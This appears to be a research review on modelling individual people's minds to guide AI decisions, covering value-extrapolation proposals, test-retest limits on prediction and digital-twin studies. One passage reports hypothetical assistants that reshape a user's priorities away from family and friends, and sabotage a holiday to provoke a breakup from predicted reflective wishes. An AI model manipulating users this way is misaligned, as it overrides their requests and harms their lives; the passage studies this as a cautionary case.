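# How accurately individual human minds can be modelled to guide AI decisions

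## What a model of one person's mind is, and how an AI would use it

A person model is any model that predicts how one particular individual would answer, choose, feel or judge. Psychologists have long built simple ones from questionnaires, and economists fit them to people's purchases and gambles. A newer method uses large language models, which learn to continue text from very large collections of human writing. A researcher describes a real person to the language model and has it answer questions as that person would. Most of this work aims at a cheap substitute for survey respondents and experimental subjects. A more ambitious use is to have an AI system decide what to do by consulting a model of each person the decision affects. Whether that could work depends on how accurate such models are, and "accurate" has several meanings that are easily confused.

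### The decision procedure

The AI lists the actions open to it. For each action it queries the model of each affected person and gets back a predicted response, for example how highly the person would rate the action after considering it at length. It then combines the predictions across people and takes the action that comes out best. In symbols, if rᵢ(a) is the response of person i to action a, and wᵢ is the weight that person i carries, the AI picks the action a that maximises

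Σᵢ wᵢ E[rᵢ(a)]

where E stands for the expected value, since a model usually gives probabilities for several responses and not one certain response. Adding up is only one way to combine people, and a designer could instead protect whoever fares worst or require broad agreement.

A model is useful because an AI that acts thousands of times a day cannot stop to ask everyone, and because people often cannot judge an option they have never seen. However, errors in the model's predictions directly affect the AI's choice. Suppose an AI schedules repairs in a building with three tenants and picks the option with the highest total rating. The tenants would each rate day work 55 out of 100, and they would rate night work 70, 70 and 10, because the third tenant sleeps lightly. Day work has the higher total, 165 to 150. But if the model assumes the third tenant resembles her neighbours and predicts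 70 for her too, the total for night work rises to 210 and the AI schedules the repairs at night.

### Proposals that rely on it

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which says that a superintelligent AI acting for everyone should do what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Its opening example involves one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his "volition", because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. To work out Fred's volition, the AI starts from knowledge of him, which might be a complete readout of his brain state or only an approximate model of his mind. It adds what it knows about the world, such as where the diamond is, and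 computes what the better-informed Fred would choose. Yudkowsky did not specify this computation, calling it "something complicated".

He described three ways an extrapolation could fail. It has "spread" when its result is unpredictable. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI cannot know or compute. It has "muddle" when Fred contradicts himself, so that he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. All three weaken the case for acting, and they weaken the case for steering towards a particular outcome faster than the case for preventing one. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

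Yudkowsky also rejected simple vote-counting, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A person model for this purpose therefore has to predict what someone wants, how strongly they want it, and how far the prediction can be trusted. It also has to cover the influence of other people, because everyone grows up among others. Yudkowsky conceded that social interaction is probably intractable for real-world prediction, and added that individual volition is no easier. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because it conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live.

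Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to state a goal of this sort precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI what to pursue by describing a process that would determine it, instead of listing the values. Christiano claimed that his version was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

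The LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, in which Christiano answered critics, describes a process centred on one person thinking. Someone records neuroimaging data from a volunteer. A formal definition then identifies the volunteer's mind through an imaginary brute-force search for a model that explains the data. The definition places this modelled person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where they can think for as long as they need, build tools and create colleagues before outputting a number. The AI acts to make that number high. It only has to reason about what the number would probably be, without running the search or simulating the environment.

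Several critics doubted that the modelled person would stay the same person. One imagined a subject who is shut away for decades with a moral question, grows resentful or ill, and answers wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first create a very pleasant place to work, and probably a community to work in. He granted that their values might change in other ways. For example, a person who discovers that they are hypothetical may revise their view of how much hypothetical people matter. Others pointed out that small early choices about the environment could compound, and that one person would have to keep their own values from drifting while organising a society of copies.

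Another objection in the same thread concerns prediction. Christiano had argued that an AI can hold sound beliefs about the result without computing it, for example that the modelled person would condemn torture. The critic replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original. The definition still identifies exactly the same person, but an AI that has only the definition can no longer conclude anything about torture. To reach the right conclusion, it would need other evidence about people, which Christiano hoped it would get by watching or asking them. So even with a mathematically exact definition of someone's considered judgement, the AI has to work from an approximate model of the person.

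*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (Sotala, 2023) describes a much more everyday version, based on how people care for one another. A person simulates a friend, predicts what the friend would want, and finds the thought of the friend getting it rewarding. Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but a friend of his collects them, and simulating her enjoyment of a new one pleases him. He suspects that people already run such simulations in nearly every social situation, from paying at a grocery store to carrying a table with someone, and that care adds one component, the reward. If so, an AI that predicts people well enough to follow their instructions would already have most of what it needs to want to satisfy them.

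Sotala admits that people often mispredict what others want. His answer is that he would want to correct his mistakes. If the friend lost interest in dolls, for example, he would want to know so that he could serve her better. He also recognises that the drive could be limited to one person or a small group, in which case good models of those people would not help the rest of humanity.

These proposals require very different things of the model. Sotala's needs predictions about familiar wants, which the person can confirm or correct soon afterwards. Christiano's needs a model of only one person, but the model has to follow that person through an unbounded stretch of thinking that no living human has done. Yudkowsky's needs a model of everyone, and the wishes it must predict range from those a trivial distance from people's present ones (Fred and the boxes) to those a present-day person would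 find incomprehensible. Experiments that compare predictions with what people say and do can test the least demanding of these predictions directly, but their results apply to the most demanding only by extrapolation.

### Four things a model may predict

Fred's boxes also show that "what would this person want?" can mean several things. A model may predict a person's answer (what he would say if asked), his act (what he would do), his well-being (how well things would go for him), or his endorsement on reflection (what he would approve after learning more and thinking longer). Fred says he wants box A, and he takes A if left to himself. But he would be happier with B, and he would endorse B once he knew where the diamond was. An AI could therefore hand him the wrong box even if its model predicted his answer and his act perfectly.

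What people say can also differ from what they do. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him, and he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. But he made the decision because he hates Steve, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. A model that had learned only from Fred's stated principles would fail to predict the decision, while one that had learned only from his decisions would fail to predict that he would later repudiate it. Language models start out closer to what people say. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to simulate research subjects with language models, points out that internet text reflects what people say online more than what they do in the world.

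An AI can predict a person correctly and still be misled if it has picked the wrong target. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on inner conflict in the people an AI serves, describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some mechanism that turns these into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better mechanism would have produced.

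The essay gives two cases. In one, a user asks an assistant to make her more productive at work. The assistant notices that friends, family, sport and art compete for her attention, so it makes her care less about them. In the other, a user asks for a nice place to go on holiday with his partner. The assistant simulates years of his inner dialogue, concludes that on reflection he would want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Both assistants may have predicted their users correctly, but the first fulfilled the request at the expense of the rest of the user's life, and the second overrode the request because of what it predicted the user would want on reflection.

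Some researchers doubt that preference is the right thing to model. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argued that the standard concept of preference doesn't adequately define human values, and proposed defining them as the mental representations that encode the brain's value function. On this view, a record of someone's choices is evidence about their values, but inferring values from it requires an assumption about how the two are connected.

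The four targets also differ in how well researchers can check predictions about them. A researcher can check a predicted answer by asking the person, and a predicted act by watching them. Well-being is harder to check because the evidence is usually what people later report about their own lives. Endorsement on reflection can be checked when the reflection requires only a small change, such as learning a missing fact. A researcher can show Fred the inside of the boxes and ask him again. For larger changes, the idealized person whose verdict would settle the matter does not exist. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if that person would approve of it after some idealizing procedure, and lists candidate procedures. One gives the person all relevant information. Others add vivid acquaintance with the facts, remove biases,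 or let representatives of different perspectives argue or vote to a conclusion. These procedures may give different results, and where they do, a prediction of "what she would endorse" has no right answer until someone chooses a procedure.

Most published accuracy figures therefore concern the easiest target. Anthis and colleagues note that researchers have tested language-model simulations mainly on well-established instruments and well-studied populations, such as the General Social Survey in the United States. A high score on such tests does not show that a model can predict what people do, how they will fare or what they would come to approve of, each of which needs a separate test.

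### How the main kinds of model work

A trait questionnaire reduces a person to a few scores, for example on the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The modeller then predicts that person's behaviour from what people with similar scores have done.

A choice equation assigns a value to each option and converts the differences in value into the probability that a person will choose each one. The modeller fits a few numbers in the equation to the person's past decisions. In one common equation, an amount M that arrives after D days has the present value M / (1 + kD), where k measures the person's impatience. Someone with k = 0.01 values 100 dollars in 100 days at 50 dollars today, so the model predicts that she will probably take 60 dollars now rather than wait for the 100. Such models are easy to inspect, but they cover only the kinds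 of decision that someone has written an equation for.

A language model works from a persona, a description of the person in ordinary text, rather than an equation, and produces the continuation that its training makes likely. The persona may be a single line about age, sex and ethnicity, or it may be very long. Park and colleagues, whose work Anthis and colleagues review, interviewed each of 1,052 people for an hour or two and put the transcript into the prompt. A persona with detailed information about one real individual produces a digital twin, and there are now enough direct tests of twins against the people they represent to need separate treatment. Researchers can also train the language model further on behavioural data, as Binz and colleagues did with the results of 160 experiments.

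The method has weaknesses that follow from how it works. Mentioning a person's ethnicity in the prompt may make the output more like text written about that group than text written by its members, and small changes in the prompt's wording can change the output a great deal. Companies also train these systems to be agreeable assistants, which may explain why GPT-4 was more trusting than human players in one set of trust experiments. On personality questionnaires, language models have reproduced the broad patterns in human answers but failed on single items, and their answers show much stronger correlations between traits than people's do. Anthis and colleagues class this last problem as "alienness", meaning that the output looks human on the surface but comes from a process unlike a human one. Alienness matters most when an AI considers an action unlike anything in the data, because resemblance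 to past answers then gives little assurance that the next one will be right.

A brain simulation would copy the process that produces a person's responses, while the other methods copy patterns in the responses. In principle, it could serve all four targets, because the operator could give the simulated person information and time to think, then ask again. Yudkowsky and Christiano both allow for this approach, but nobody has built a simulation that reproduces a particular person, so it remains a proposal.

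### Levels of fidelity and how to score them

A model can match people's answers at three levels. It can match the item mean, which is the average human answer to one question. It can match the spread, so that its predicted answers vary as much as real ones do. It can also predict each person's deviation, which is how far that person's answer is from the item mean. Individual fidelity means predicting these deviations accurately, beyond getting the mean and spread right.

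Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the others. In the largest test that Anthis and colleagues cite, by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across 70 experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. That is a strong result for group averages. Gao and colleagues found that language models failed to reproduce the spread of human choices in a game where each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Human choices ranged widely around a median of 17, while the models almost always chose 19 or 20. Neither study measures whether a model can tell one person from another.

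Researchers often report an accuracy score, calculated by dividing the average absolute error by the range of the answer scale and subtracting the result from 1. A perfect predictor scores 1. The correlation across people measures how well the predictions for one question rank people in the same order as their real answers. It is 1 when the predictions and real answers have a perfect increasing linear relationship, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when people with higher predictions tend to have lower real answers.

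Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers are 40, 60, 60 and 80. A model that predicts the mean, 60, for everybody makes errors of 20, 0, 0 and 20, which average 10, so it scores 0.90 even though it doesn't distinguish between people. A second model predicts 60, 80, 80 and 100. It is wrong by 20 every time and scores 0.80, but it ranks all four people correctly and gets the distances between them right. A third predicts 60, 40, 80 and 60. Its predictions have the same average and spread as the real answers but are matched to the wrong people.

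| Predictions (real answers: 40, 60, 60, 80) | Accuracy score | Predicted mean | Spread | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0.90 | 60 | none | undefined, since the predictions do not vary |
| 60, 80, 80, 100 | 0.80 | 80 | correct | 1 |
| 60, 40, 80, 60 | 0.80 | 60 | correct | 0 |

The model with the highest accuracy score uses no information about individuals, and of the two models that score 0.80, one ranks the four people perfectly while the other does not rank them at all. The score also rises when people give similar answers. If the four had answered 58, 60, 60 and 62, predicting 60 for everybody would have scored 0.99. An accuracy score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from predicting the item mean for everyone. Accuracy also has an upper limit, the test-retest ceiling, because people do not answer the same question identically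 twice.

Which failure matters depends on the decision. If the AI must choose one action for all four people and adds up their predicted ratings, the first model, which predicts 60 for everybody, gives the correct total of 240, while the second gives 320. If the AI can instead offer a service only to those who would rate it above 70, it would offer the service to nobody if it used the first model, missing the fourth person, and to the wrong person if it used the third. With the second model, it would offer the service to three people, two of them mistakenly. But an ordinary survey that revealed the true average would let the designer subtract 20 from each of the second model's predictions, which would make them all correct. No such correction can fix the first model, because it contains no information about how the four people differ.

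People are partly unpredictable, so a model should often give a probability instead of a single answer. Its probabilities should then be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated without capturing how individuals differ. If 70 people in 100 would accept an offer, a model that gives all 100 a 70% chance of accepting is perfectly calibrated. A model that correctly gives half of them a 95% chance and the rest a 45% chance is equally well calibrated and much more useful.

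A rule like Yudkowsky's, under which the AI stops and calls a human when it is too uncertain, would depend on calibration. Suppose a designer lets an AI act without asking whenever the model gives at least a 90% chance that the person would agree. If the model gives 95% in cases where only 70% of people would agree, the AI will act against the wishes of 30 people in every 100, rather than the 5 its figures imply, and the safeguard will not trigger in any of those cases.

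## How consistently people answer the same question twice

A person who rates a proposal at 70 out of 100 today may rate it at 55 next month without being able to describe any change of mind. A model given the same information both times makes the same prediction, so it gets at least one of the two answers wrong. This inconsistency limits the accuracy of every predictor, from a short questionnaire to a language model with a long persona. Researchers estimate the limit by asking people the same questions twice.

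### The test-retest ceiling

Take one person's deviation from the item mean on one question, d. Part of it is stable signal, s, which returns when someone asks the question again. The rest is noise, n, which does not:

d = s + n

Assume that the noise is unrelated to the signal, so that their variances add up, and let r be the stable share of the total:

r = Var(s) / Var(d)

Two rounds of answers are enough to estimate r. The person's deviation is s + n₁ the first time and s + n₂ the second time. If the noise terms n₁ and n₂ are unrelated, the two deviations have only s in common, so their correlation equals r.

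Now consider any prediction p. The model makes it without seeing the answer, so assume that p is unrelated to the noise. Its covariance with the answer then comes entirely from the stable part: Cov(p, d) = Cov(p, s). Dividing by the standard deviations, and using the fact that the standard deviation of s is √r times that of d, gives

Corr(p, d) = √r × Corr(p, s)

If people's first and second answers to the same question correlate at r, the correlation between a prediction and a single answer cannot exceed √r. The share of variance that a prediction explains is the square of its correlation, so that share cannot exceed r. If r is 0.64, a model that perfectly predicts the stable part of everyone's answers will correlate at 0.8 with their next answers and leave 36% of the variance unexplained.

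The estimate of r can be too high or too low. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Lasting changes of opinion can look like random noise, although a model could learn the new opinions. Asking again after a few weeks is a compromise between these errors, but measuring how opinions change over years requires different evidence.

### What comes back after four weeks

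*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a data set of answers from 2,058 people in the United States to 500 questions asked over three rounds. A fourth round repeated 88 of the questions, taken from classic experiments on biased judgement and from a study of purchase decisions. The accuracy score between people's first and second answers averaged 81.72%, which is only 22.55 percentage points above the 59.17% expected from random guessing.

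Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed 49 of these questions, all with ordered answer scales that they converted to run from 0 to 100. The median gap between the two answers was about four weeks. They found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. On these questions, a predictor with no information about the noise therefore cannot explain more than 61.2% of the variance, or correlate with single answers at more than about 0.78.

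Group averages hid nearly all of this inconsistency because about as many people changed their answers in one direction as in the other. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, 45.42% of people supported more deportations of those in the country illegally when first asked, and 45.09% did so in the last round. The share who refused a hypothetical vaccine went from 45.10% to 44.80%.

The variances that Ahn and colleagues report can also be used to work out how large different predictors' errors would be. In the table, noise is treated as independent from one occasion to the next, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

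| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the new answer | Variance explained | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item mean for everyone | undefined | 0% | 26.0 |
| The person's earlier answer, unchanged | 0.61 | 37% | 22.9 |
| The earlier answer, moved towards the item mean | 0.61 | 37% | 20.6 |
| The average of four earlier answers, moved towards the item mean | 0.73 | 53% | 17.9 |
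| Perfect knowledge of the stable signal | 0.78 | 61% | 16.2 |

An earlier answer predicts a later one better when it is moved towards the average answer across people, because an unusually high or low answer is probably extreme partly because of noise. Averaging several earlier answers also helps, since their noise partly cancels. However, even a perfect estimate of the stable part of a person's answers leaves a typical error of 16 points, compared with 26 for a model that treats everybody as average.

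The table also shows that a person's earlier answer is not the best possible predictor of their next one, because the earlier answer is itself noisy. Toubia and colleagues express the accuracy of their digital twins as a percentage of people's retest accuracy. This comparison is useful, but a very good model could score above 100%.

### General tendencies and particular tastes

Ahn and colleagues divided the stable signal into two parts. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this tendency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 points came from stable differences on particular questions. In their example, one person likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less than most people do.

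Suppose that person's deviations are +30 for jazz, −20 for cilantro and +5 for tea. The general tendency is their average, +5. Subtracting it leaves person-by-question differences of +25, −25 and 0. A model that used only the general tendency would predict that this person likes all three slightly more than average, which is badly wrong for cilantro.

The person-by-question part was about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency, and it also matters more for decisions. When an AI adds up predicted ratings to choose an action, someone who rates every action 10 points higher than their neighbours do adds the same 10 points to each total, which doesn't change the choice. People influence the choice by rating some actions higher than others, and language models have so far recovered only about a tenth of this kind of signal.

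Personality and ideology may matter more than the "general tendency" suggests, because it measures only how high a person's answers are on average. If a strong conservative supports five policies and opposes another five, the effects cancel in that person's average and appear as person-by-question differences. Some of the 54.8 points may therefore come from broad traits that a model could learn, and others from isolated preferences, such as a dislike of cilantro. The split does not show how much comes from each.

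Consistency also varied with the subject of the question. When people stated their own support for ten policies, 74.6% of the variance in deviations was stable. When the same people estimated how much of the public supported those policies, the figure was 52.8%, and on the other 29 questions it was 52.3%. A ceiling measured on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another. Ahn and colleagues could not measure the stable share in 18 other studies, because participants had answered each question only once. They used the 61.2% figure instead and estimated that person-by-question signal made up 47.8% of the variance in those studies. If the true stable share were 40%, their estimate would drop to 26.6%.

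### Questionnaires and behavioural tasks

Psychologists usually report consistency as test-retest reliability, which measures how well two sessions agree about the differences between people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, measured it for seven well-known laboratory tasks and one questionnaire. Three groups of 50, 62 and 42 undergraduates did the tasks twice, three weeks apart. The researchers used the intraclass correlation:

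reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

It plays nearly the same role as r, but it also counts a shift in the group's average, such as improvement with practice, as unreliability. Its square root is a rough cap on how well any predictor could correlate with scores from a single session.

| Measure | Reliability | Rough cap on correlation |
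|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | .70 to .91 | .84 to .95 |
| Go/no-go task: pressing a key when one should hold back | .76 in both groups | .87 |
| Stroop task: slowing when a colour word has ink of another colour | .60 and .66 | .77 and .81 |
| Flanker task: slowing when nearby arrows point the wrong way | .40 and .57 | .63 and .75 |
| Stop-signal task: time needed to cancel a response | .36 and .49 | .60 and .70 |
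| Number task: faster left-hand responses to small numbers | .22 | .47 |
| Navon task: faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters forming it | 0 | 0 |

Several of these tasks are famous because they work so dependably on groups. In one project that repeated experiments in many laboratories, the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt. But an effect replicates easily when nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, and that similarity lowers the reliability of individual differences, which Hedge and colleagues call the "reliability paradox".

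Subtracting one measurement from another makes scores even less reliable. In the first group, reaction times in the flanker task had a reliability of .74 when the surrounding arrows agreed with the central one and .66 when they conflicted. The difference between these times, which is supposed to measure a person's control over distraction, had a reliability of only .40. A person who is generally fast is fast in both conditions, so subtracting one time from the other removes much of what distinguishes that person from others. The measurement error in the difference was only about 15 milliseconds, but people differed so little that this was enough to make their ranking unreliable.

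Low reliability can therefore mean either that each person is erratic or that people are much alike. A person model's predictions will miss by a lot if people are erratic, but if they are alike, the average answer to each question already predicts everyone well and the model can add little.

Unreliable measurements also make poor inputs. Hedge and colleagues use a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904, which says that noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

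observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Errors in the go/no-go task and stop-signal times correlated at .52 in their data, and the correction raised this to an estimated .90. For a person model, the formula can be used in reverse to estimate how much unreliability lowers the observed correlation. If flanker scores with a reliability of .40 were perfectly correlated with the stable part of an answer whose stable share was .612, the observed correlation would be only about .49.

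Risk-taking shows a similar gap between questionnaires and tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* distinguishes measures of people's attitudes to risk, measures of how often they take real risks, and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Frey and colleagues gave people 39 measures of all three kinds and extracted a general risk factor, a score for what the measures have in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor had a reliability of .85 over six months among 109 people who took the measures again. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, which used the same data, reports that no single behavioural measure was as reliable.

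The general factor accounted for 61% of the variance that the statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, money, traffic and recreation, accounted for the rest. For example, someone who is bold when climbing mountains may be cautious with savings. The general factor's share was far larger here than in Twin-2K-500, as expected when all the measures concern one trait.

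These comparisons favour questionnaires partly because a questionnaire score averages many answers, whereas the 61.2% figure from Twin-2K-500 describes single answers. A reliable questionnaire also may not predict behaviour, since people may describe themselves the same way every month and still be wrong about what they do. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* notes that questionnaires and tasks meant to measure self-control correlate only weakly. It adds that tasks depend less on self-insight or the wish to look good, which is a reason to keep using them despite their noise.

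Better design can make tasks more reliable. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that, in a study of more than 250 people, reliability rose with the number of trials, and that trait-like stability may require more than one session. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the flanker, Stroop and related tasks that push people to process the conflicting information. Some gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials, while Hedge and colleagues used 720 in their flanker and Stroop tasks. The low reliability of the standard versions therefore comes partly from their design, and the limits it sets on prediction do not show how predictable people are in general.

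### Is the noise really random?

"Noise" means only the part of an answer that a person did not repeat when asked again. They may have misread the question, clicked the wrong button, been tired or worried about money, or just had an argument. These causes are noise to a model that has no information about them. If the model could observe them, its predictions would be related to the noise, and the derivation of the ceiling would no longer apply.

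The ceiling therefore depends on the information the model has. If observed causes account for a share k of the total variance, the ceiling rises from r to r + k. For example, if information about people's circumstances on the day could explain a quarter of the noise in Twin-2K-500, the ceiling would rise by 9.7 points, from 61.2% to 70.9%. Nobody has shown that a quarter is the right figure, and identifying the causes will require experiments on situations and social influence.

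Changes in wording cannot explain the noise in repeated answers, because Toubia and colleagues gave each person the same version of every experiment both times. A mood that raised or lowered all of a person's answers together cannot explain much of it either. Ahn and colleagues found that shifts in people's average deviation accounted for only 1.3 of the 38.8 points. However, a mood could push answers in different directions, for example by making a technology seem both riskier and less useful, and such effects would largely cancel in the average. Overall shifts were larger when people estimated public support for policies, where 9.7% of the variance came from people guessing higher or lower across the board on one occasion than on the other.

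Another possibility is that people often have no settled answer to report. Noise made up about a quarter of the variance when people stated their own support for policies, and nearly half on the 29 questions outside the policy task. This fits the idea that people recall existing opinions about policies but work out their answers to the other questions on the spot. The evidence is weak, though, because the sets of questions differ in other ways, including their answer scales.

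Whether a model should predict the noise in a person's answers depends on its purpose. An AI forecasting what someone will buy on Tuesday would benefit from knowing that they will be tired and impatient. An AI meant to do what they would endorse on reflection might do better to ignore the effect of a bad night's sleep, even if it could predict that effect exactly.

### Preferences formed while answering

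Asking a question twice in identical words can also hide how much the answer depends on the wording. In Twin-2K-500, people were more willing to take a risk when a problem described the outcomes as losses instead of gains, and they gave higher estimates after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one. These effects appeared in both rounds. But each person saw the same version twice, so someone strongly influenced by the wording could give the same answer both times and count as perfectly consistent. The ceiling may therefore be lower than 61.2% for an AI that describes its options in its own words.

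Those experiments gave different versions to different people, so they do not show one individual contradicting themselves. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did show individuals doing this, in work on preference reversals that they began publishing in 1971. They had the same people choose between pairs of gambles and separately put a price on each gamble. A typical pair was similar to a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, each worth $9 on average. Many people chose the gamble they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the other.

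Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversal by how people arrive at each answer. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it down too little, while someone choosing between gambles pays more attention to the chance of winning. On one interpretation, these people had no preference between the gambles until the task led them to form one. A more conservative reading is that they did have a preference, and either pricing or choosing distorted it. A model would then have a correct answer to find, but someone would still have to decide which method to trust.

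People may choose a likely win over a long shot every time and still put a higher price on the long shot every time, so repeating the questions averages out noise but does not remove the contradiction. Even if a model predicted both responses perfectly, an AI would give the person the likely win if it used the predicted choice and the long shot if it used the predicted prices. The designer could have the AI compare predictions for several ways of asking and consult the person when those predictions conflict. But the person may form the preference only while settling the contradiction, in which case their answer would not show which earlier prediction was right.

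## Tests of digital twins against the people they copy

Researchers test a digital twin by building it from one set of a person's answers and comparing its predictions with another set from the same person. The largest tests, all in the United States, seem to contradict each other. In one, twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. In another, twins were barely more accurate than a language model that had no information about the person. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the predictions and how closely the test questions resembled the material used to build the twins.

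### How researchers build and score a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, asking fixed questions about their life story and their views on society, along with follow-up questions. Transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), filled in a Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

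Every twin uses the same language model. The prompt contains the person's transcript, their survey answers or both, followed by up to four new questions and an instruction to answer as that person would. The researchers remove the person's answers to those questions from the prompt. For personality questions, they remove every answer about the same trait, so that the model cannot infer someone's extraversion from other extraversion items. They also exclude 27 GSS questions that overlap with the interview, leaving 150. The score is the share of questions on which the twin picks the same option as the person.

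The first version of the study, from 2024, reported a figure of 85% on the GSS. This does not mean that twins gave the person's answer 85% of the time. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, it is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the twin matches) / (share of their own answers people repeat two weeks later)

On the same scale, agents with only demographic facts reached about 70%, so the interview was worth about 15 points.

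An earlier analysis used GPT-4o. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the raw percentages with some simple comparisons. The last column below divides each percentage by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated.

| Basis of the prediction | GSS answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
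| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The ratio makes every method look better than it is, since giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. The 20.2-point gap between that approach's accuracy and people's own consistency is a better measure. Demographic facts close 1.1 points of the gap, the interview closes 10.1, and the interview and surveys together close 13.5, or two-thirds. On these questions, a twin with a detailed persona captures a good deal of what distinguishes one person from another.

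The model finds some answers in the interview and infers others. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and give grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work. The model does not need much material. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%.

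Twins predicted personality moderately well. On trait scales from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.47 for twins with both interview and survey answers, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample average for everyone and 0.30 for people's own retest. On the economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, richer personas built from interviews and surveys did not help. With all choices on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The correlation between twins' and people's choices fell from 0.56 with demographic facts to between 0.45 and 0.50 with the richer personas.

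People's own choices correlated at 0.90 across the two weeks, so noise does not explain this failure. The games were also the part of the study where participants acted with money at stake instead of describing themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how this affects their behaviour when incentives change. This result matters more than the GSS score for an AI that has to predict what someone will do, and not just what they would say.

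Five of the researchers have a commercial interest in the method. Three co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, another holds equity in it, and the fifth co-founded a different simulation company. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Academic researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers and the twins' predictions, but the interviews remain private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the twins that depend on them.

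### The Columbia study

Twin-2K-500, the public data set whose repeated answers supplied the test-retest ceiling, builds its personas from survey answers instead of interviews. Each persona contains one person's answers to more than 500 questions and is about 128,000 characters long. Of the questions, 279 concern personality, and the rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, biases in judgement and purchases. Toubia and colleagues gave the personas to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to predict answers they had held back. The twins' average accuracy score was about 72%, or 88% of people's retest accuracy. But the test did not compare these personas with simpler ones, and it used well-known experiments that may have been in the model's training data.

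Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both weaknesses in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team, mostly based at Columbia University, published the study in *Science Advances* in September 2026. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or to apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the studies, publicly committing to the outcomes and basic performance measures before collecting data. Each twin then received the same questionnaire as its human counterpart, including any random variations in wording. The main results come from twins run on GPT-4.1.

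| Persona in the prompt | Accuracy score | Mean correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full: answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No language model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

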